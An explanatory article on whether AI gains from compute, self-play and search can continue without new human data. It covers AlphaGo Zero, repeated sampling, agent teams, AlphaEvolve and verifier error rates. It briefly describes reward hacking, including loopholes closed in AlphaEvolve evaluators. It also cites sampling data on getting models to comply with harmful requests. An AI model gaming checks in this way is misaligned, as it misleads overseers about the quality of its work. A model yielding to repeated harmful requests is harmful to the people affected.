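# Scale-free AI gains: can progress from compute and search continue without new data?

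## What it means for AI to improve without new data

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns from text that people wrote. In recent years developers have also begun giving models problems whose answers a program can check, letting them try many times, and training them on the attempts that pass. Since the model produces this training material, the procedure seems to need no further human writing, and a developer with more computing power could in principle keep repeating it. Mathematics is the natural comparison, because mathematicians have long extended it by proving and checking, with little need for observations from outside.

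*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers currently build AI systems. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts a very large body of human text well. Several stages of fine-tuning follow. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its trainer has set (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Over the past year, these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computation they use. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the model can still give better answers by using more inference compute, which is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. For example, it can write out long reasoning before it answers, or produce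 many answers and search among them.

In the cycle of generating, checking and training, a model first generates candidate solutions to a problem. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, so it limits the number of problems for which checking can find a correct solution. A verifier, which may be a proof checker, a test suite, an answer key or another model, then decides which candidates are correct. Training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like those that passed, and the cycle repeats. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually refers to training that reinforces attempts that pass an automatic check. Expert iteration refers to repeated rounds of searching, keeping the solutions that pass and training on them.

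The strictest verifiers work on formal proofs, which are written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a program check every step. Autoformalization is machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into such a language. Without an outside check, a model may have to select among its answers using its own judgment, and the generation–verification gap is how much its answers then improve. Weak checks risk reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the check's designers wanted to measure.

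### The data ceiling

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text for pretraining later this decade. Even with unlimited text, pure imitation should level off somewhere near human level, because a network trained to predict human writing is marked wrong for a continuation better than the person's, just as it is for a worse one.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that expert data might impose such a ceiling. Tsvi raised the same objection in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. Demski had pointed out that successive models wrote like schoolchildren, then undergraduates, then graduate students, and argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped there. Tsvi answered that the data came mostly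 from people, so it would make sense for progress to stop within the human range. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as it stood.

Demski replied that the ceiling depends on the training signal, and that developers had already raised it twice. A model that only imitates can at best match what people can produce in quantity. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to turn its text predictor into ChatGPT in 2022, trains on people's ratings of answers. Its ceiling is what people can judge, and most people can recognise a better answer than they could write. In practice the ceiling is lower, because raters work fast and the model of their preferences is imperfect. With the reasoning models of September 2024, developers added tasks that can be graded precisely. The ceiling for those tasks is what a test can check, even if no person could write the answer or recognise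 it as correct.

This raises the limit only for tasks that have a test. For everything else, Demski relied on "some amount of generalization", the hope that habits of reasoning that work on gradable problems also work elsewhere. Tsvi doubted that the essential habits are in the training data, since mathematicians publish finished arguments and leave out the false starts. This objection is stronger against pretraining than against the cycle, which generates its own false starts and trains on the outcome. But that reply doesn't answer Tsvi's broader point that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas nobody has yet had. Some of the evidence in the exchange is now out of date. Demski conceded that if a model were asked to prove a new theorem, its proof would typically contain a basic logical error that was hard to spot. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could list an AI-constructed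 proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The clearest case of a system passing the human level without human examples comes from the board game Go, and it is older than any of these language models. In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The AI company DeepMind built a program, AlphaGo, that did start from human examples. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger one, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

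AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, dropped the human games. It learned only by self-play, that is, from games the system creates by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its network takes a board position and returns a list of move probabilities **p** and a number v, its estimate of who will win. Before each move the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, exploring most the continuations that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The search yields a new list of probabilities, **π**, which usually favours much stronger moves than **p** does. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

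l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The middle term pulls the network's initial guess towards the result of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. The network thus learns from the search results, so the next search starts from better guesses and gets further. Each iteration consisted of 25,000 games. A new network replaced the best one so far in generating games only if it won more than 55 percent of a 400-game match against it.

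The small version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with AlphaGo Lee's 3,739. On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

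In two comparisons in the paper, AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself without human games, outplayed programs that had learned from them. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network ever did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also had handcrafted features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

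The ratings also separate the effect of training compute from that of inference compute. Without any search during play, the final network scored 3,055, slightly below the program that had beaten Fan Hui. With five seconds of search per move, it scored 5,185, so inference compute added more than 2,000 points.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (December 2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) then published a fuller evaluation, *AlphaZero*, with much longer training for Go. AlphaZero's opponents were Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, both champion programs that relied on rules and features refined by human experts.

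| Game | Self-play games, 2017 | Training time, 2017 | Training time, 2018 | Result, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 9 hours | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 12 hours | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 13 days | won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

DeepMind used the same method across games but trained a separate network for each one. A network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

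### What made Go suitable

AlphaGo Zero's designers listed the knowledge of Go they had built into it: the exact rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the equivalence of rotated or mirrored positions. Chess and shogi helped show which of these mattered. Their rules lack that symmetry, pieces can act across the whole board, and games can end in draws, yet the method worked with little change, so the symmetry was useful but not essential. All three games have exact rules, a definite result and an endless supply of new positions.

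Exact rules let the program simulate the consequences of any move using only computation. Getting a certain result was harder, even in Go, because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the borders. DeepMind avoided this problem by training with Tromp–Taylor scoring. Self-play supplied new positions, with some deliberate randomness to keep the games varied. It also adjusted the difficulty automatically, because, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, each small improvement in the player improved the quality of the games it learned from.

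Every game of Go also has a winner, even one between two players moving at random, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from on its first day. In mathematics, by contrast, a random string of symbols is almost never a proof, so a system that started by guessing at random would have almost no successes to reinforce. This is why the cycle in mathematics has usually started from human work. AlphaProof, DeepMind's adaptation of the AlphaGo design to theorem proving, began with a corpus of proofs that people had formalised, according to *The Second Machine Turn* (Asvin G., 2025).

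Asvin G. argues that self-play needs a clean signal, which mathematics can get from formal proofs but not from proofs in ordinary language, where a plausible argument can hide a flaw. Searching for a proof is also harder than searching in a board game. A chess game might last 40 moves with perhaps 30 legal choices at each, while a significant proof can take hundreds of steps, each chosen from an effectively infinite set. One bad inference also ruins everything after it, whereas a weak move in Go often does little harm.

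### What counts as new data

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat AlphaZero as a puzzle about information. Its networks are large and play at superhuman strength, yet they came from nothing but the rules of a game and a learning algorithm, both of them simple to describe. One standard measure of the information in an object is its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A program containing the rules, the algorithm and the random numbers used in training could output the finished network, so

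K(network) ≤ K(rules) + K(algorithm) + K(random numbers) + a constant.

If a short generator supplies the random numbers, everything on the right is small. By this measure AlphaZero learned next to nothing.

The measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real observer has. For such an observer, the rules already contain perfect play. Finzi and colleagues propose a different quantity, epiplexity, which counts the structure that an observer with limited compute can extract from data. Computation can increase it. Their example is mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without receiving anything from outside. They state explicitly that epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness on any other task.

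Computation can substitute for some data, and "no new data" is a coherent condition. A workable test is to count an item as new data if the system could not have computed it from what it already had.

Text that people write to improve the system, such as fresh worked solutions, counts as new data. The original pretraining text does not, because it already exists when the cycle begins, but it is a large body of human writing that AlphaGo Zero did without. Problem statements count if people have to supply them, but not if the system makes up its own. Answer keys also count, and each one can only check answers to the problems it covers.

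Experimental results also count as new data, even though nobody composed them. A chemist who wants to know how a new compound behaves must measure it, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace the measurement. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because, they argue, the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. Their objection is strong wherever a simulator approximates something else, but much weaker in Go or formal mathematics, where the simulator only has to implement the rules correctly.

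It is hard to decide whether the information in a verifier counts as new data. The rules of Go and the Lean proof checker embody human knowledge, but people supply it once and it applies to an unlimited number of games or proofs. A fixed, general verifier like these is best treated as part of the method, while a test suite for a single piece of software is closer to an answer key. If the verifier is a model trained on human ratings, keeping it accurate as the answers change may require more ratings, which are new data.

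### Scale-free gains and three claims about them

A scale-free gain is an improvement that needs no new human data and that a developer can repeat by running the same method with more compute. A gain from laboratory results does not qualify, even if no person records them, because each new result requires another experiment. People who expect scale-free gains can mean three different things by the term.

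The most modest claim is that more compute keeps helping. Performance continues to rise, perhaps by ever smaller steps.

A stronger claim is that adding compute keeps improving performance at the same rate, where the rate could be measured per tenfold increase in compute or per year. If every tenfold increase in compute C adds the same amount b to performance P, then P = a + b log₁₀ C, and each further gain of b requires ten times as much additional compute as the last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Under this formula, performance would rise by b every year, but only while compute kept growing at that pace. If performance were instead proportional to compute, it would grow exponentially as compute did.

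The strongest claim is that improvements compound, so that each round makes the next one larger or means it needs fewer resources. Genewein and colleagues connect this with hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity. A simple example is dx/dt = kx², whose solution x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t) becomes infinite at time t = 1/(kx₀). Real systems meet some obstacle well before that, and Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

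AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for the modest claim, at least up to 40 days of training. It is less encouraging about the rate of improvement. The small network went from random play to beating AlphaGo Lee's level in 36 hours, while a network twice as deep finished about 1,450 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee after 40 days. These were separate runs, so the comparison only suggests that progress slowed. The gains did not compound, because late iterations needed the same 25,000 games and 1,600 simulations a move as early ones, and skill at Go does not help design a faster chip or a better learning algorithm.

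### Scale-dependent algorithms

"Scale-free" is compatible with "scale-dependent", a term from research on algorithmic progress, although the two sound like opposites. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines scale dependence using compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute an old algorithm needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute a new algorithm needs to reach the same level. An improvement is scale-dependent if this ratio changes with the size of the training run, and scale-independent if it stays the same. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 6 over its predecessor, the LSTM, in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and about 28 in runs of 10¹⁷.

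Scale dependence is thus a comparison between two algorithms and doesn't specify where the training data comes from. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, but the models still trained on human text. A method can both depend on scale and improve without new data, and RLVR may be an example. Forethought thinks RLVR probably works better at larger scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. Part of the reasoning is that a model must already solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models may succeed too rarely. If that is right, more compute for RLVR alone will not make up for a weak starting model, and strong starting language models have so far been trained on a great deal of human text.

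## Generating many candidate solutions

The cycle depends on getting at least one correct solution out of many attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Coverage is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which may be a few or more than anyone could pay for.

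Take three problems that a model solves on 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% of its attempts:

| Attempts per problem | 10% problem | 0.1% problem | 0.001% problem | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The model solves about one more problem with each hundredfold increase in attempts, but only because each problem is a hundred times harder than the last. If only one attempt in a trillion solved a fourth problem, the next hundredfold increase, to 100 million attempts, would give the model a 0.01% chance of solving it.

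### Repeated sampling

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to give one model the same problem many times. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues did this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs whose fixes can be tested automatically, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

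Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the faults, while one attempt each with the stronger GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%. The models are long out of date, but the shape of the curves is still of interest. For most models and tasks, coverage roughly followed

−log(coverage) ≈ a k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the problems. This is a power law. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved.

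Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this power law surprising. By the formula for pass@k, the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a power law, and their data confirmed this for individual problems. The average failure rate falls more slowly because the model soon solves the easy problems, leaving a tail of problems with very small p, each of which is likely to be solved only when k reaches roughly 1/p.

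They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). If success rates are spread evenly down to zero, b is 1 and doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share. If b is 0.25, many more problems have success rates near zero, and halving the unsolved share takes 16 times as many attempts. Llama 3 8B Instruct is an exception that supports the explanation. In data on attempts to make models comply with harmful requests, it complied with every request within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and its curve fell faster than a power law.

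The returns to repeated sampling therefore depend on the mix of problems as well as on the model. A smooth curve on one benchmark is weak evidence about a single open problem, because the curve averages over many problems, including easier ones, while the result on the open problem depends on its own p.

### Building on earlier attempts

Independent attempts can't build on discoveries made in failed ones. Suppose a solution needs five discoveries, and the model makes each one on one try in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds one time in 100,000. If a program can confirm each discovery separately, a search that keeps the confirmed discoveries needs about ten short tries for each, or about 50 in all.

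Several kinds of search exploit this. Tree search extends promising partial solutions, as AlphaGo Zero did with sequences of moves. Evolutionary search keeps a population of complete programs and makes variants of the better ones. Agents, which are models that use tools and run code over many steps, can also work in teams and share results as they go.

Amazon's CompoundingKernel system writes GPU kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. It stores every correct kernel in a tree, linked to the kernel it came from, and a language model chooses which to develop further and in what direction. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with a conventional tree search that chose by a fixed formula. In equal time, the model-led search did better on 35 of 38 problems because it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. Its choices were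 only about as good per attempt. On one problem, 76 of the 270 steps on the path to the best kernel brought no speedup or caused a slowdown, so a search that extended only its fastest kernel would have missed that path.

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) measured how much sharing helps. They used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid games that come without instructions. They deliberately chose a model that rarely solves these games, Claude Sonnet 4.6, although newer models solve them easily. Teams of five agents with a shared log solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team took 33 independent agents, which used 4.9 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

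The advantage came from only four of the 25 games. In one of them, all 64 solo attempts failed, while 65% of team runs succeeded. The solo success rate, p, could still have been above zero, but if it had been above about 4.6%, 64 straight failures would have had less than a 5% chance. At a rate of 4.6%, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21% of the time.

Sharing did not always help. Independent agents did better when each could write at most about 400,000 tokens. On a set of command-line tasks where agents could not reliably tell which intermediate result was better, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Agents need a way to recognise progress to achieve the reduction from 100,000 attempts to 50.

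### Diminishing returns for a fixed model

Many tasks have a score to maximise instead of a simple pass or fail. If the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is approximately

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so while the first hundred attempts put the expected best about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, increasing the number to 10,000 adds only about 1.3 more. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this model to interpret results on 12 long tasks, including kernel writing, structural design and formal mathematics. Fifty independent agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did. On one task, doubling an agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from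 52.0 to 52.7.

Wang and colleagues got better results from the same 100 agents by splitting them into ten teams of ten, each with its own forum, and keeping the best team's result. This raised the score by 27% on average across 12 tasks. More than half of that average gain came from one task, formalising advanced mathematics, where the score rose from 19.0 to 54.8 out of 100. The gain on the other 11 tasks averaged about 12%. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where they tried it, apparently because agents copied one another and settled on one solution too early. The best team size remains uncertain because they ran only a few teams of 100.

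Larger teams can still help when the work divides into parts. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents six hours to recreate large programs from scratch. On pandoc, a document converter, a single agent's program passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that. Because the time was fixed, 1,024 agents also used far more compute than one.

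Other systems slowed down in the same way. In CompoundingKernel, which ran more than a thousand agents at once, the first 2% of candidates delivered 81% of the total gain. This is partly because the score had a ceiling and many of the later tries went to hard problems with little room for improvement. Qu and colleagues concluded that the rate of reliable measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did.

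*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) describes a similar plateau with four agents. On one programming-contest problem, their average best score rose only 1.2% over the second half of the budget, and letting the agents communicate did not remove the plateau. Making them drop their session history could help. On another problem, a team that did so finished with a score 15% higher than that of agents working separately.

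*AIRA_2* (2026) proposes a formula for agents that do machine learning research, in which performance depends on

g(N, t) = α log(γt + 1) log(βN + 1),

where N is the number of agents, t is time, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. Performance is then 100g/(g + 1). Both logarithms imply diminishing returns, and the product means that extra agents are of little use without time to work. The formula also assumes that performance approaches 100 as either quantity grows without limit. A good fit over a modest range therefore can't show that enough agents would eventually solve everything.

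All these measurements support the claim that more compute keeps helping, at least over the ranges tested. They give little support to the claim that each doubling of compute brings the same gain, and none to compounding gains, because the same model makes the first attempt and the 10,000th.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-documented case of evolutionary search in mathematics. It works as follows:

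1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores the result.
2. The system puts some of the better programs so far into a prompt, and a language model writes modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program for a fixed time and gives it a score.
4. The best of them join the population from which the next prompts draw, and the process repeats.

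Keeping only the top scorers would soon fill the population with near-copies. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve therefore preserves variety, for example by evolving separate subpopulations, called islands, or by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexities.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues reported on 67 problems, most of which asked for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. They usually had AlphaEvolve write programs to search for these objects instead of writing the objects themselves. A language model call takes far more compute than checking one candidate object, so they gave each evolved program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One call could thus lead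 to a search through millions of candidates.

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. The improvements were small. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four mathematicians on the team, said that a specialist might have achieved any one of them in a few months, but the team took a day or two for each, often without being expert in the field. Terence Tao, another of the four, warned that AI's results in mathematics are "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", though this study, unusually, did publish its failures.

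#### The human contribution

Most of the human effort went into stating the problem so that a search could make progress on it. One problem asks how many cylinders can all touch one another. An evaluator that only counts contacts gives no credit for near misses, so it can't guide the search towards a solution. Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead, and the search became faster and more successful. They also had to close loopholes that allowed reward hacking. Setting up a problem typically took them up to a few hours. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), by contrast, specialists spent many months refining their goals and scoring before AlphaEvolve reached valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues may have needed less time because they chose problems that the literature already stated as optimisations.

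How a problem is stated can matter more than the search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems at $20 each. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Sampling in rounds, with some earlier programs in the prompt but no selection of the best, matched or beat it on six. On one inequality, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

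Recordings of evolutionary runs also raise doubts about how much the evolution contributes. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of four open systems. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had previously deleted. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of edit, although structural changes were more likely to improve a program's score. In the mathematical runs, the best program after 100 iterations was typically only six edits from the starting point, and most of the effort had gone into dead-end branches.

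#### Where AlphaEvolve is weak

AlphaEvolve works best when candidates' scores rise smoothly as they get closer to the answer. It searches for examples, which can establish only one side of a bound. A dense packing of circles shows that at least that density is possible, but showing that no packing is denser requires a proof. Georgiev and colleagues found the system good at combining standard ideas that nobody had had time to combine, but thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

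Matrix multiplication shows both the successes and the limits of generating many candidate solutions. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. For very large n-by-n matrices, the number of operations needed grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the known upper limit on ω. Earlier researchers had turned one approach into an optimisation problem in which every valid solution proves an upper limit on ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) enlarged that problem and lowered the limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve accounted for about 40% of the improvement, and a conventional optimiser designed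 by people accounted for the rest.

Three months later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 9/4 (2.25), as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). AlphaEvolve had been tuning an optimiser inside a framework that people had fixed, so it could improve the fourth decimal place without getting close to 2.25.

### Is it only brute force?

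Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed. Mathematicians disagreed about how significant the result was. The essay *Brute intelligence* quotes Andrew Blumberg, who said it was exactly what one would expect of AI, a concise counterexample that people had missed because searching for it was a pain. Tao thought the example was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

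Trying many candidates and discarding the failures is a kind of brute force, and its success depends on where the candidates come from. Suppose a solution is 100 tokens long and each token is one of 50,000. Choosing tokens at random produces that solution with a probability of about 10^(−470), which is too low for any computer to overcome with more attempts. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance produces it about once in 38,000 attempts, and one that gives each a 95% chance needs about 170. Real problems have many acceptable solutions, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest improvement at each token can be worth more than a hundredfold increase in attempts.

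Some results of repeated sampling look like brute force. When Brown and colleagues gave Pythia-160M, a tiny model, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems, the share it solved rose from 0.27% to 57%. They checked only the final answers, so lucky guesses counted. Guessing helps much less when the answer must be a working program. Every Pythia model they tried, including one 75 times as large, failed every competitive programming problem after 10,000 attempts. They suspected that the models had seen too little code in training.

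A model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing will, in principle, eventually solve every problem. But if each attempt has a 10^(−12) chance of success, the first success takes a trillion attempts on average, which is impractical for a developer. Experiments with AlphaEvolve showed a milder version of this limit. On an easy problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but was still better value. On the harder problem of constructing Nikodym sets, which are sets of points that satisfy a condition on lines, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

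When p is that small, raising p helps more than raising k. For one kind of Nikodym set in the plane over a field of q elements, AlphaEvolve on its own found sets that saved only about q log q of the q² points. After Georgiev and colleagues told it that a saving of about q^(3/2) was possible, it immediately found sets with savings of that order. The hint included no method, but it had to come from people who already knew the result. It also left the language model unchanged, so the next problem would need its own hint.

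## Checking the candidates

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Before anyone can use the right attempt, or train a model on it, a verifier has to pick it out from the wrong ones, which may outnumber it by thousands on a hard problem. Verifiers differ in what a pass guarantees and in how much new human work they need.

| Verifier | What a pass guarantees | What people must supply | How it fails |
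|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A formal statement of each problem, or a check of a machine translation | The statement may differ from the intended theorem |
| Test suite | The program gives the right results on the tested inputs | Tests for each program | Faults outside the tests get through |
| Answer key | The final answer matches the key | The answer to each problem | Lucky guesses pass, and the key may be wrong |
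| Model judging informal proofs | Nothing for certain, though a pass makes correctness more likely | Usually some graded proofs for training | The judge misses real flaws and invents others |

Checking a candidate against an answer key takes the least computation, since a program only has to compare two answers. Running tests or checking a formal proof usually takes much less computation than generating the candidate did. A model judge may have to reason about a proof at length, and developers often run it many times.

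### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve, but a completed grid is quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to attempt, such as quickly proposing a new diet, because it takes years to find out whether the diet helps people. Preparation can make checking easier. Once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, each attempt is trivial to mark.

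Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easy the solutions are to check, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable, in this sense, to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A developer can check many solutions at once.
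4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The law is a rule of thumb, since Wei proposes no scale for ease of training or verifiability. The main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But Wei notes that a benchmark that failed them would be unlikely to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few tasks that could have counted against the law.

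Solutions to most open problems in mathematics are not easy to check. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the vast majority of these problems require a proof of a general statement, and only a few require an object that a short program can test. For the rest, either the proof must be formal or somebody must judge an informal one.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Wei's fourth condition, that the check should track quality closely, becomes more demanding as problems get harder. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is right, and that a verifier passes every right attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 5,000 attempts, it will pass about five right ones and 50 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. In general, if p is the chance that an attempt is right, s the chance that the verifier passes a right attempt and f the chance that it passes a wrong one, then

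share of accepted answers that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Five million attempts would produce about 5,000 right answers and 50,000 wrong ones, and the share would still be 9%.

With a perfect checker, f is zero and every accepted answer is right. The search then succeeds if at least one attempt is right, and the chance of that in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%.

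A verifier that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones, even if its error rate stays the same:

| Share of attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, if 1% of wrong attempts pass | The same, if 0.01% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 9% |

Repeated checking helps less when the checks share blind spots, and a model that overlooks an error once is likely to overlook it again. If each check passes 1% of wrong attempts, two independent checks would together pass only 0.01%. But if a tenth of the wrong attempts that fool the first check also fool every later one, the rate can never drop below 0.1%. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, about half of the accepted answers would then be wrong, no matter how many checks the developer ran.

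Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this limit in small programming tasks. They let models try each task until a solution passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran that solution on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the first set but failed the second. For some of these models, a solution that passed the standard tests was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could close the gap.

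They also subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that passed the verifier. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even when computation carried no penalty. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a solution that passes after a long run of failures is more likely to be a false positive. These models are old, but the formula applies to any model and any verifier that makes errors.

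### Answer keys and test suites

An answer key can be used to check only the final answer. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a key can't be used to check proofs. Keys also contain mistakes. *Heimdall* (2025) trained a model to check solutions and ran it on the reference solutions to 8,192 problems from a synthetic mathematics dataset. The model marked nearly half of these solutions as incorrect with high confidence. It can be wrong too, but the dataset's maintainers had already found that this data slightly harmed training and planned to remove it.

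Programs written to check answers to open problems have had similar trouble. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that two problems were withdrawn from a benchmark in July 2026 because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

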